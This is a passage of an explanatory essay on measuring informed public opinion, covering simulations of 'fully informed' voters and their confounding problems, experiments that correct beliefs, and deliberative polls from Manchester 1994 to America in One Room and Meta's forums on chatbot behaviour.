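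Althaus's policy results are the clearest evidence against a general rule that information moves opinion to the left or to the right. Compared with the surveyed public, his simulated public was less conservative on social, environmental and equal rights issues, but more conservative on morality and the scope of government. In foreign policy, it wanted the United States to be more involved abroad but less inclined to use force. Althaus had observed in 1998 that polls can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were equally knowledgeable.

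These mixed effects may be one reason votes change less than policy opinions do. Suppose a voter learns more about politics and comes to favour stricter environmental rules and a smaller role for government. The first change might draw her towards the Democrats and the second towards the Republicans. She could still vote as she did before, even though learning more had substantially changed her opinions on both issues.

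## Do the simulations measure the effect of information?

The simulations change one thing about each person, a quiz score, and treat the change in predicted opinion as the effect of information. This is right only if uninformed people, once informed, would on average think like the informed people who share their background. To write this down, let Y(1) be the answer a person would give if informed, whether or not she actually is. Let K be 1 for informed people and 0 for uninformed people, and let D stand for background. The method needs the following to be true, where E means the average:

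E[Y(1) | K = 0, D] = E[Y(1) | K = 1, D]

A survey can measure what informed people want (the right-hand side), but not what uninformed people would want if they were informed (the left-hand side), because nobody has informed them.

The equation concerns only averages, so it allows people of the same background to disagree. In a 2008 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the method, explained why averages may be enough. What informed shoppers buy on average is a poor guide for any one shopper, who can choose for herself. But everyone has to live with the same policy, so a researcher only needs to know how knowledge would change the distribution of opinion.

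Even the averages can mislead, as Group A in the earlier example shows. In that group, 40% of informed members and 60% of uninformed members supported the policy. Suppose the whole gap comes from a trait the survey never recorded, such as trust in strangers. People with the trait support the policy 30% of the time and people without it 80% of the time, regardless of how much they know about politics. If 80% of the informed have the trait, their support is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40%. If 40% of the uninformed have it, their support is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60%. Teaching the uninformed about politics would not change their support, but the simulation would predict a 20-point fall.

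### What else informed people have in common

Interest in a subject can affect both what people know and what they want. In Caplan's example, people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, probably because they liked reptiles before they learned about them. He thinks this is a smaller problem in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. The Brexit simulation may be an exception, because its survey tested people's knowledge in 2017, the year after the referendum. If disappointed Remain voters had started following politics more closely by then, their votes would partly explain their knowledge, which is the reverse of what the model assumes.

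Cognitive skill is harder to separate from knowledge. Someone who easily remembers how parliamentary committees work may also find it easier to follow an argument about taxes, and that ability may affect her opinions more than her knowledge of committees does. Controlling for education removes only part of the difference in skill, because people with the same degree vary in skill too.

Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, doesn't regard this as a fault. Both count certain "cognitive styles and strategies" as part of being informed, along with a stock of political knowledge that affects how a person handles new facts. On that definition, the simulation estimates what people would think after years of following politics. This is arguably closer to the philosophers' ideal, which includes reasoning well, but it isn't the effect of information alone.

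People also learn from experiences such as going hungry or facing racism, and quizzes don't test this knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij considers this objection and replies that the model preserves such knowledge by holding income, race and similar traits fixed. That works if informed and uninformed people in the same category have had similar experiences. But the lowest income band can include both someone who lost a job last month and someone who has been poor all her life. If the person who lost a job is more likely to do well on the quiz, the simulation replaces the other person's opinions with ones that come from a milder experience of poverty.

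A political scientist reanalysed surveys from the five American presidential elections between 1992 and 2008 and found reasons to take these problems seriously. One check replaced political knowledge with the number of adults in the household, which has no obvious connection to how people vote. Adding this variable and its interactions significantly improved the model's fit in three of the five elections. Bartels had used the same kind of test to argue that information mattered, but passing it appears to be only weak evidence for that conclusion.

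Another check changed how authoritarian and egalitarian people's values were but kept their knowledge the same. In nine of twelve comparisons, the confidence intervals for the resulting votes overlapped with those for "fully informed" votes. The researcher concluded that the simulated changes most likely came from the psychological traits of informed people. That conclusion is a little too strong, because overlapping intervals don't show that two effects are the same size, and learning about politics may itself change people's values. But the comparison shows that a simulation can produce much the same votes without giving anyone more information.

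### Traits that nobody has measured

Once researchers suspect a trait, they can measure it and add it to the model. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, was more concerned about traits that nobody has thought of. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, he replied to Caplan's work on the political views of educated people and economists. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund thought this wise, but pointed out that people had learned from history to control for these factors and that it was "hasty to suppose that history is over". He thought it would be reasonable to worry that some other trait might be common among educated people and distort their judgment by more than their education improves it, though he did not say that such a trait existed.

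Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that the worry applies to political quizzes as well as to education. He says that if a critic names a particular trait, researchers should build a better model. If the critic can't name one, he thinks the objection amounts to demanding certainty, which no electoral system can provide either, because low turnout or technical failures may also distort the result. This may be a good argument that acting on a simulation is legitimate, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate.

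A hidden bias would not have to be very large to make the simulations inaccurate. Suppose a trait is 30 percentage points more common among informed people than among uninformed people of the same background, and that having it makes someone 20 points more likely to vote Remain. This creates a six-point gap in support for Remain between the two groups (0.3 × 20). If three-quarters of the public are uninformed, the simulation will show an information effect of 4.5 points even if information has no effect on how people vote. The main referendum model estimated an effect of 5.1 points, and adding just three questions about authoritarian attitudes halved that estimate.

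### Do informed people just follow their party?

Informed people have also heard more from politicians. In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller argued that public opinion depends heavily on messages from political elites, such as party leaders. People who pay close attention receive more of these messages and are better at recognising and rejecting those that don't fit their outlook. As a result, the best-informed people have the most ideologically consistent opinions.

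Zaller measured attention with the same sort of factual quiz that Althaus used to measure knowledge, which suggests an objection to the simulations. A Republican who can name the Speaker of the House probably also knows what Republican leaders think about taxes. If she got her opinion on taxes from them, simulating a top score for a less attentive Republican shows what that person would think after hearing more from the party. The less attentive Republican would become more partisan, but not necessarily better informed about taxes.

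Ahlstrom-Vij replies that following a party can be a sensible way to use information. In Zaller's account, citizens "pick and choose" among the positions elites offer, based on their own interests, values and experience. Ahlstrom-Vij calls this a division of ideological labour, in which ordinary people rely on specialists who share their values. He adds that they do not follow blindly. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that people can form opinions without clear messages from elites, and that ethnic attachments can outweigh party loyalty. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that better-informed people will be more polarised along party lines. He doesn't want a model to remove this disagreement, because much of it comes from people's basic beliefs about who deserves what.

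This is a good reason for a busy voter to take advice from politicians who share her values, but how well that works depends on the quality of the advice. Zaller rejected the idea that elites dominate the public, where domination means getting people to hold opinions they would not hold "if aware of the best available information and analysis". Ahlstrom-Vij points out that a correlation between what elites say and what the public thinks can't establish indoctrination. By the same reasoning, a correlation between quiz scores and opinions can't rule it out. To find out, researchers would have to check whether people who follow politics know the facts that matter for a policy, and whether learning those facts changes their minds.

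### General knowledge and specific facts

Delli Carpini and Keeter defend quizzes on general political knowledge on the grounds that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so the exact mix of questions matters little. But in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) studied knowledge of facts that bear directly on a policy, such as whether crime is rising and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to hold political views they would not otherwise hold, and that measures of general political knowledge don't adequately capture this effect.

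People can miss specific facts that are prominent in the news. In April 2026, after the Trump administration had closed USAID and cancelled many aid projects, KFF (2026) asked Americans whether the administration had cut spending on foreign aid. Thirty-six percent said they didn't know enough to say.

A general quiz can mislead when most high scorers lack the relevant fact. Suppose crime has fallen, half the public score highly on the quiz, and everyone has the same background. A pollster asks people whether they support more spending on prisons.

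| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who know that crime has fallen | 30% | 10% |
| Support among those who know | 20% | 20% |
| Support among those who don't know | 60% | 40% |

Support is 48% among high scorers (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60) and 38% among low scorers (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40), so the poll finds 43%. The usual simulation gives low scorers the opinions of high scorers and raises the figure to 48%. But if knowing about the fall in crime is the reason support is 20% among people who know about it and 60% or 40% among those who don't, telling everyone would lower support to 20%. A politician who wanted to estimate that informed opinion would get closer with the original poll than with the simulation.

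Zaller's account may explain how high scorers who don't know that crime is falling could come to favour prisons more than low scorers do. If politicians of both parties compete to look tough on crime, people who follow politics will hear more of these messages, and they can learn their leaders' position without learning about the fall in crime.

Knowing a specific fact may also be correlated with other traits, so Gilens ran randomized experiments as well. In these experiments, a researcher gives a relevant fact to randomly chosen respondents and compares their answers about the policy with everyone else's. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in interest, skill, party loyalty and any unmeasured traits, so that they differ only in whether they were given the fact.

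Gilens found that specific facts changed people's political judgments, most of all among people with high general knowledge. This may seem surprising, since these people have more existing opinions and arguments to set against a new fact. Gilens concludes that general knowledge, and the mental abilities that go with it, help people work out what a new fact means for a policy. This supports Althaus's view that being informed involves more than knowing separate facts. But it means that high scorers who lack a relevant fact may be further from their own informed opinion than low scorers are.

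The experiments are better evidence that particular facts matter than of what a fully informed public would think. Gilens ran a simulation on the experimental groups, but an estimate that combines a top quiz score with a new fact still depends partly on the quiz, and randomization removes confounding only from the effect of the fact.

### Experiments that correct people's beliefs

Later researchers have disagreed about how far facts change political opinions. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes an older literature that was sceptical, largely because people reason towards conclusions they already favour. More recent work finds that people usually shift their views towards the evidence. In the 2026 study, a large number of balanced facts lastingly changed Republicans' beliefs about the integrity of elections,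 which is different from changing their policy preferences.

Researchers have even disputed whether corrections change beliefs. A meta-analysis of 75 studies concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science had, on average, failed. The estimated effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) rejected that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. If they are right, people generally accept corrections, but it is still unclear whether their policy preferences change too.

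Foreign aid is the clearest case in which the simulations measure the effect of information. Far fewer Americans thought the country spent too much on aid after KFF told them the true figure. The share fell in every political group, though the groups remained far apart, with 50% of Republicans, 39% of independents and 15% of Democrats still answering "too much". KFF asked the same people twice without a control group, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed the purpose of the question. But Gilens had already found in a randomized experiment that telling people the size of the aid budget changes their opinions. In a separate survey experiment, correcting stereotypes about affordable housing and its effects on local communities significantly increased support for building it, often most for projects close to the respondent's home.

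Immigration is the strongest case on the other side. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, from the CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, describes an experiment that corrected people's beliefs about immigrants' behaviour. People accepted the corrections, but their attitudes to immigration changed little. Instead, they adjusted their standards, and thought that a smaller share of immigrants should be allowed to use welfare services than people in a control group did. The researchers interpret this as people protecting their existing attitudes.

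That may be right, but some people may have wanted the same thing all along. Suppose a man believes that half of immigrants use welfare and says the share should be 40%. He learns that the real share is 20% and now says it should be 15%. He may be looking for a new reason to oppose immigration, or he may always have wanted a share somewhat below the real one, whatever that is. In the second case, learning the real share changed his answer without changing the policy he wants.

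Other experiments found small effects on policy views, but they corrected beliefs about what other people think. *Public Opinion Perceptions, Private Support, and Public Actions of US Adults* includes an experiment with 354 students, some of whom learned how many gun owners support background checks and waiting periods. Their estimates of this support were higher, and more accurate, than the other students' by more than a standard deviation, but the information increased their own support for the two policies by only 4% to 7%. The students already broadly favoured gun safety policies, so their support had limited room to increase.

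*Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports a similar result from Brazil around the 2022 elections. Correcting people's beliefs about others' opinions slightly reduced support among Lula's voters for policies on abortion and the Amazon (a standardised effect of about 0.04 for each). The effects on support for racial and social quotas were inconsistent. These results are little help in estimating informed preferences, because people can learn that many gun owners support background checks without learning whether the checks work.

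The aid and immigration experiments are harder to reconcile, since people in both were given facts about the subject of the policy and seem to have accepted them. The most likely explanation is that the facts played different roles in people's opinions. Whether the country spends "too much" on aid depends directly on how much it spends. But someone who cites welfare use as a reason to oppose immigration may oppose it mainly because of its effects on culture or jobs. Correcting their belief about welfare would then remove one of their reasons but not the main one.

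A fact can also affect different people's interests differently. According to *On the relationship of perceived inequality and policy preferences*, telling people where they stand in the income distribution has had limited effects on how much redistribution they want. Where researchers did find an effect, people who learned that they were poorer than they had thought tended to want more redistribution, and those who learned that they were richer tended to want less. These changes could offset each other in an average for the whole sample.

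How much information changes people's opinions depends on which fact they were missing and whether their opinion rested on it, and a general quiz doesn't measure either. A small change in policy views therefore doesn't show that information can't change people's views, and the large change on aid doesn't show that ignorance explains most political disagreement.

### When another fact reverses the change

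The prison example raises a problem for the idea of being fully informed, and better statistics would not solve it. If general knowledge increases support for new prisons and news about falling crime reduces it, a third fact could increase it again. For example, if researchers showed that longer prison sentences had caused much of the fall in crime, some people who had decided that new prisons were unnecessary might want them in order to keep crime low. Evidence about what prisons cost, or how they affect prisoners' children, could change their minds once more.

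Adding facts therefore doesn't necessarily move opinion steadily closer to what people would think if they knew everything. A researcher who saw support for prison spending rise from 43% to 48% might expect more information to raise it further. If support then fell to 20%, the researcher might expect it to keep falling. The researcher couldn't tell from either result where opinion would end up. Railton's suggestion that an informed preference can be worked out through a series of small changes in belief faces the same difficulty. Even if the series ends in the same place whatever the order of the facts, the result depends heavily on where the researcher stops.

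In practice, "fully informed" has to mean informed about a particular set of facts, which researchers should name whenever they report a result. "Support for prison spending among people who know that crime has fallen" is a narrower claim than "informed support for prison spending", but an experiment can test it. A result also deserves more confidence if it holds up when people on both sides of the issue add further facts, especially ones they expect to reverse it. On prisons, supporters and opponents of new spending would each add their best evidence, and researchers would check whether opinion still changed.

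## What happens in a deliberative poll, and how far do opinions move?

A deliberative poll works much like the prison test just described. It compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, so it doesn't depend on the simulations' assumption about what uninformed people would think. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, say the method combines an equal chance for everyone to be heard with careful discussion, which democracies struggle to have at once.

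### The procedure

Organisers first draw a random sample from a list, which gives everyone on it the same chance of selection, but the list can leave people out. America in One Room, a national poll held in 2019, sampled registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in its discussions of immigration.

Interviewers survey the whole sample before inviting anyone to the event. This records opinions as an ordinary poll would and lets researchers compare the people who later attend with those who stay at home. But many respondents have never thought about the questions and make up an answer on the spot, so if they answer differently a month later, they may not have changed their minds.

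People who accept the invitation receive a briefing booklet that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board with members from opposing camps usually checks it for accuracy and balance, though a booklet can still tilt opinion by leaving things out. Participants also start following news about the subject and discussing it with friends and family. Fishkin and Luskin consider this news and discussion useful but one-sided, since people mostly talk to others like themselves and choose sources they already agree with.

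At the event, organisers assign people at random to small groups so that they meet others they would not normally talk to. A moderator encourages quiet members, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group hears the main arguments on each side. A bad moderator could steer the group, and confident members could still dominate it. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts and politicians who disagree. These questions are mostly about costs and consequences, which have no agreed answer, so one unusually persuasive speaker could affect the result.

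Finally, participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in private. They don't vote as a group or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority. Some may still give the answers they think the organisers want.

Some polls also survey a control group twice, without a briefing or discussion, to allow for events that affect everyone. For example, if a political scandal breaks between the two surveys, support for a policy might fall from 60% to 45% among participants and from 60% to 55% in the control group. The estimated effect of the deliberative poll is then a fall of 10 points rather than 15. This assumes that, without the poll, participants' support would have changed as much as the control group's, which is less certain if the two groups differed from the start.

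### Manchester, 1994

The first deliberative poll began in Manchester on Friday 15 April 1994, when 301 people met to discuss crime. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports that interviewers questioned 869 people from the electoral register, 74% of those they had tried to reach, and invited them all. They offered £50, a free weekend in a good hotel, a tour of a television studio and the chance to question politicians on television. About 35% of those interviewed came, or roughly a quarter of those originally selected.

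The researchers compared participants with the people who stayed at home on 102 questions, and found statistically significant differences on 14. Chance alone would produce about five, and most of the differences were small. The main exception was knowledge, where participants were 7 to 11 points more likely to know the answer to five of eight factual questions before the weekend began. People willing to spend a weekend discussing crime may also be more willing to change their minds about it, and the comparison can't rule that out.

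Over the weekend, participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours with experts and two with members of Parliament from the three main parties. They learned a lot about crime and punishment. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%.

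Participants' general political knowledge did not improve over the weekend. One question, which was also in the quiz used for the Brexit simulations, asked whether there were about 100 members of Parliament. The share who got it right went from 69% to 67%, even though everyone had just spent two hours questioning MPs. The weekend therefore raised only policy-specific knowledge, whereas a simulation raises only the general score. A third survey ten months later found a significant rise in general knowledge, perhaps because the event had made people more interested in politics.

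Average opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. The table shows six of them, scored from 1 for the strongest opposition to 5 for the strongest support. The last column shows how many people crossed the midpoint.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Gave a different answer | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% | 12% |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 | 53% | 9% |
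| Imprison only dangerous criminals | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% | 29% |
| Protect the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60% | 26% |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% | 8% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% | 18% |

The largest change in the table, on sending more offenders to prison, is 0.49 points, or about 12% of the length of the scale. Participants became less enthusiastic about prison and more protective of suspects' rights, but most still wanted stiffer sentences. They also became keener on reducing crime through firm school discipline and less keen on doing so by reducing unemployment and poverty, so opinion did not simply move to the left.

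### Net change and gross change

On the death penalty, the average hardly moved, although 42% of people changed their answer. Net change is the shift in the average, and gross change is how much individuals move in either direction. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 to 5 before and after a weekend. Half give the same rating both times, and the other half move as follows:

| People | Before | After | Total movement |
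|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2 | −24 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | +16 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | −20 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | +10 |

The movements add up to −18 points across the 100 people, an average fall of 0.18. Ignoring direction, they moved 70 points in total, an average of 0.70, which is almost four times as much. Half of them changed their answer, but only 20 switched sides.

Gross change makes a deliberative poll look more powerful than net change does, but it is also more easily inflated by random variation in people's answers. Luskin and colleagues cite Philip Converse, a political scientist who found that many people's answers to the same question, asked two years apart, varied as if they were choosing at random. Such variation counts as gross change even if nobody has learned anything. It has less effect on net change because random movements in opposite directions tend to cancel out. The Manchester poll had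 no control group, so we can't tell how many of the 42% had reconsidered the death penalty and how many would have changed their answers without attending.

### How often opinions change, and how much

The most quoted summary of these polls comes from a 2009 book by James Fishkin, who developed the method. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* reports that he found significant change on 72% of 58 policy indices from nine national deliberative polls. Each index is an average of several related questions. If deliberation had no effect, about three of the 58 would show a significant change by chance. Fishkin found about 42, so opinions clearly do change between the first survey and the last.

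But the 72% figure does not measure how far opinions move. A change is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, and smaller changes can be significant when there are more participants. Suppose individual changes on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 300 participants, an average shift of 0.023 is significant at the usual 5% level (1.96 × 0.2 / √300). With 1,200 participants, half that shift is enough.

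In Manchester, all five policy indices changed significantly, which would count as 100% in a tally like Fishkin's. But average opinion on each index moved by 0.034 to 0.062, or about 3% to 6% of the scale. An index can also hide differences between its questions. The punishment index fell significantly, but support for the death penalty, which was part of it, did not.

Votes have sometimes changed more. Fishkin and Luskin report that in a poll before the 1997 British election, the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10% of the sample's votes, and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20%. In Australia in 1999, support for becoming a republic rose by 16 points.

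Some apparent changes in opinion come from undecided people making up their minds. Involve reports that in a Danish poll on joining the euro in 2000, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, so the undecided share fell from 18% to 1%. Among people with an opinion, support rose only from 55% to 57%. This may be why Fishkin and Luskin describe the same poll as the one case in which voting intentions did not change appreciably. They suggest that Danes already knew a good deal about the European Union after six earlier referendums.

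### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 American registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Organisers also surveyed a control group of 844, which makes this poll better evidence than Manchester that the event itself changed opinions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) covers 47 proposals, which people rated from 0 to 10. Of these, 26 are classed as extremely polarized, meaning that most Democrats with an opinion were on one side and most Republicans on the other, with at least 15% of each party at the far end of its side of the scale.

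Some of the changes were far larger than any in Manchester. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal residence fell from 79% to 40%, and support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

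The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26 polarized proposals. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, counting the trade agreement, where both parties ended up in favour. But the parties usually didn't meet in the middle, as these average ratings show.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
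| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Give each newborn a bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |

In each row both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because one party moved further. Democrats who lost enthusiasm for the economic proposals mentioned the national debt and the problem of setting one minimum wage for places with different living costs. But on the Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly, from 4.6 to 5.0.

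People who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other party on all 26 proposals. This alone would be weak evidence, because someone who answers 10 can only stay put or move down, so even random answers would make these people look more moderate the second time. But control group members at 0 and 10 had the same limited room to move, and the narrowing among participants was still significant on all 26 proposals after comparison with the control group.

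Participants also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35. Neither rating changed much in the control group.

### Did the changes last?

Most of the changes in participants' policy views had faded ten months later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

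| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants kept less than a third of their original shift on immigration and about a sixth on foreign policy. Only the small change on health care lasted almost in full. The long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group, which had also changed a little by then. The net change in the bottom row also understates the movement on individual issues, because a move to the right on the economy partly offset moves to the left on everything else.

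Fishkin and colleagues argue that consulting the public is still worthwhile if opinion changes fade, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a reasonable defence of using the results to advise a government, but when estimating a full-information preference, it matters why the changes faded. If people forgot what they had learned, their opinions at the end of the weekend may still be the better guide to what they would want with more information. If they remembered it and changed back anyway, the weekend's atmosphere may have influenced them more than the facts did. Participants in the Danish euro poll still had their new knowledge three months later, so people don't always forget. The American follow-up also came during a bitter election campaign, when participants were hearing one-sided messages again.

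The weekend seemed to have a much larger lasting effect on voting, though part of the difference may have existed before it began. Just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 60% to 31%, compared with 45% to 41% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and felt surer that their opinions were worth hearing. Their evidence that participants became more engaged is fairly good. But participants were already more liberal and better educated than the control group before the weekend, with slightly more Democrats and fewer Republicans among them, so Biden's lead is a poor measure of how the weekend changed their votes. The researchers estimated that the changes in participants' policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two points,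 and by about six among people with moderately liberal scores.

### Polls about AI

Meta has used deliberative polls to ask how its AI products should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a forum on chatbots that Meta held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023, with participants joining online from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Software managed the small groups by controlling whose turn it was to speak, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was rude.

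Recruitment was much less successful than in Manchester. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested. Organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, or about 9% of those interviewed. The interviewees came from panels of people who had already signed up to answer surveys. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for any unusual interest in technology among participants. About 60% of them had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

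The controls, like the participants, had said they were interested in attending, which is a strength of the design. But 74% of the controls completed the second survey, while only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, so the groups may still have ended up different.

One set of questions was about whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service. The table gives the percentage of participants in favour before and after the forum, not adjusted for changes in the control group.

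| Condition | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| If the user is informed and can delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |

Participants came to distinguish more sharply between using data with and without people's knowledge. Much of the American increase in the second row probably came from people who had been undecided, since support rose by 11 points while "don't know" answers fell by 8 and opposition by only 3. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to say in every reply that it was a bot fell from 34% to 19%, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at registration.

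These opinions came from people who had learned something about AI but still knew little about how it worked. After the forum, 24% of American participants could say what kind of data large language models train on, compared with 20% before. The largest increase was in Germany, from 28% to 41%. Participants in all four countries also became more likely to think that AI had a positive impact, a result that suited the company that sponsored the event.

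Meta held another forum in October 2024, with about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It covered AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants wanted agents to remember earlier conversations, especially if users could control this. They also supported human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents adapted to their own culture or region over standardized ones. Any difference from the 2023 results would not show that public opinion had changed over that year, because the two forums asked people in different countries about different products.

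## What makes opinions change in a deliberative poll?

A participant who leaves a deliberative poll less keen on long prison sentences may have learned what prisons cost, or she may have got tired of disagreeing with the most confident person at her table. Her answers look the same either way. Neblo argues in *Change for the Better?* that the case for deliberation depends on which of these happened. Advocates usually start from the claims that theories of deliberation describe something attractive and that real deliberation changes people's opinions. Neblo points out that these claims justify more deliberation only if opinions change in the way the theories describe. Deliberation wastes time and money if the real causes have no moral significance, and it makes inequality worse if they are social power and conformity.

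The same applies to anyone who uses a deliberative poll to estimate a full-information preference. But comparing answers from before and after the event can't show whether it was the booklet, the weeks of reading and talking at home, the small groups or the experts that changed people's minds.

### Discussion or everything else?

In March 2002, researchers in New Haven, Connecticut, held the first deliberative poll designed to separate the effects of the formal sessions from those of the rest of the experience. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* that interviewers questioned 1,032 people in the area and that 133 came for the weekend. They discussed how much service the regional airport should offer and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning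 and taxes in the afternoon. The other half did the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire before the event, between the two sessions, and after the event.

By that midpoint, both halves had received the same booklet, had the same time to read it and talk about it at home, and spent a morning in discussion. They differed only in which issue they had discussed. The table gives average opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. On taxes, a positive score means preferring voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing to leaving each town in control of its own revenue. On the airport, it means preferring to expand flights rather than end them.

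| Issue and order | First interview | After one session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, discussed first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Taxes, discussed second | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport, discussed first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, discussed second | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On taxes, the sessions seem to have caused most of the change. People who discussed taxes on Saturday morning moved by 0.31 towards sharing, while those who spent the morning on the airport hardly moved. The second group then moved by 0.32 over the rest of the weekend, and both groups ended up with almost the same view.

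The people who discussed the airport first also give some idea of what a briefing does without discussion. By Saturday lunchtime they had received the booklet's arguments about taxes but had not yet discussed them at the event, and their average opinion was the same as at the first interview. However, they may not have absorbed much of the booklet, because their share of correct answers to two factual questions about tax sharing had risen only from 27% to 34%, compared with a rise from 24% to 64% among people who had discussed the subject. So the result may show that sending people a booklet teaches them little, rather than that information has no effect without discussion. Each session also included both small groups and a panel of experts, so the experts may have mattered more than the other participants. Separating these effects would take a poll in which some people only read, some only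 listen to the panel and some only talk.

The airport results are less clear. Opinion moved by 0.17 among people who had discussed the airport and 0.09 among people who hadn't, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Farrar and colleagues think that most of the change happened before the weekend, when participants were reading and talking at home. That is possible, but the change among people who hadn't yet discussed the airport was not statistically significant either, and by Sunday it had shrunk to 0.05. We can't learn much about changes this small from an experiment with fewer than 70 people in each half.

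Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion changes opinion less on familiar issues. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. People who have already heard the arguments may be close to their full-information position, or they may have settled on a view far from it. A weekend of discussion will have little effect in either case, so a small change doesn't show that the public was already well informed. The two issues also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't show that familiarity was the reason discussion changed opinion less on one than the other.

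Discussing taxes also made people's preferences easier to place on a single line. The four options ran from local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. Someone who likes local control best and compulsory sharing second doesn't fit this order. Preferences that do fit are called single-peaked, because they fall away on both sides of the person's favourite. Among people who discussed taxes first, the largest group whose rankings fitted the same line grew from 47% to 78% during the first stage of the poll. Among those who discussed taxes later, it grew from 56% to 63% during that stage, and then to 84% after they discussed taxes.

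When voters don't place the options in a shared order, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, so the winner depends on which options come to a vote. This can't happen when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. In New Haven, people came closer to agreeing about how the options relate without having to agree about which was best. Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants may have worked out the order for themselves or learned it from each other, but may also have picked up the order that politicians and experts conventionally use.

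### Do the people who learn most change most?

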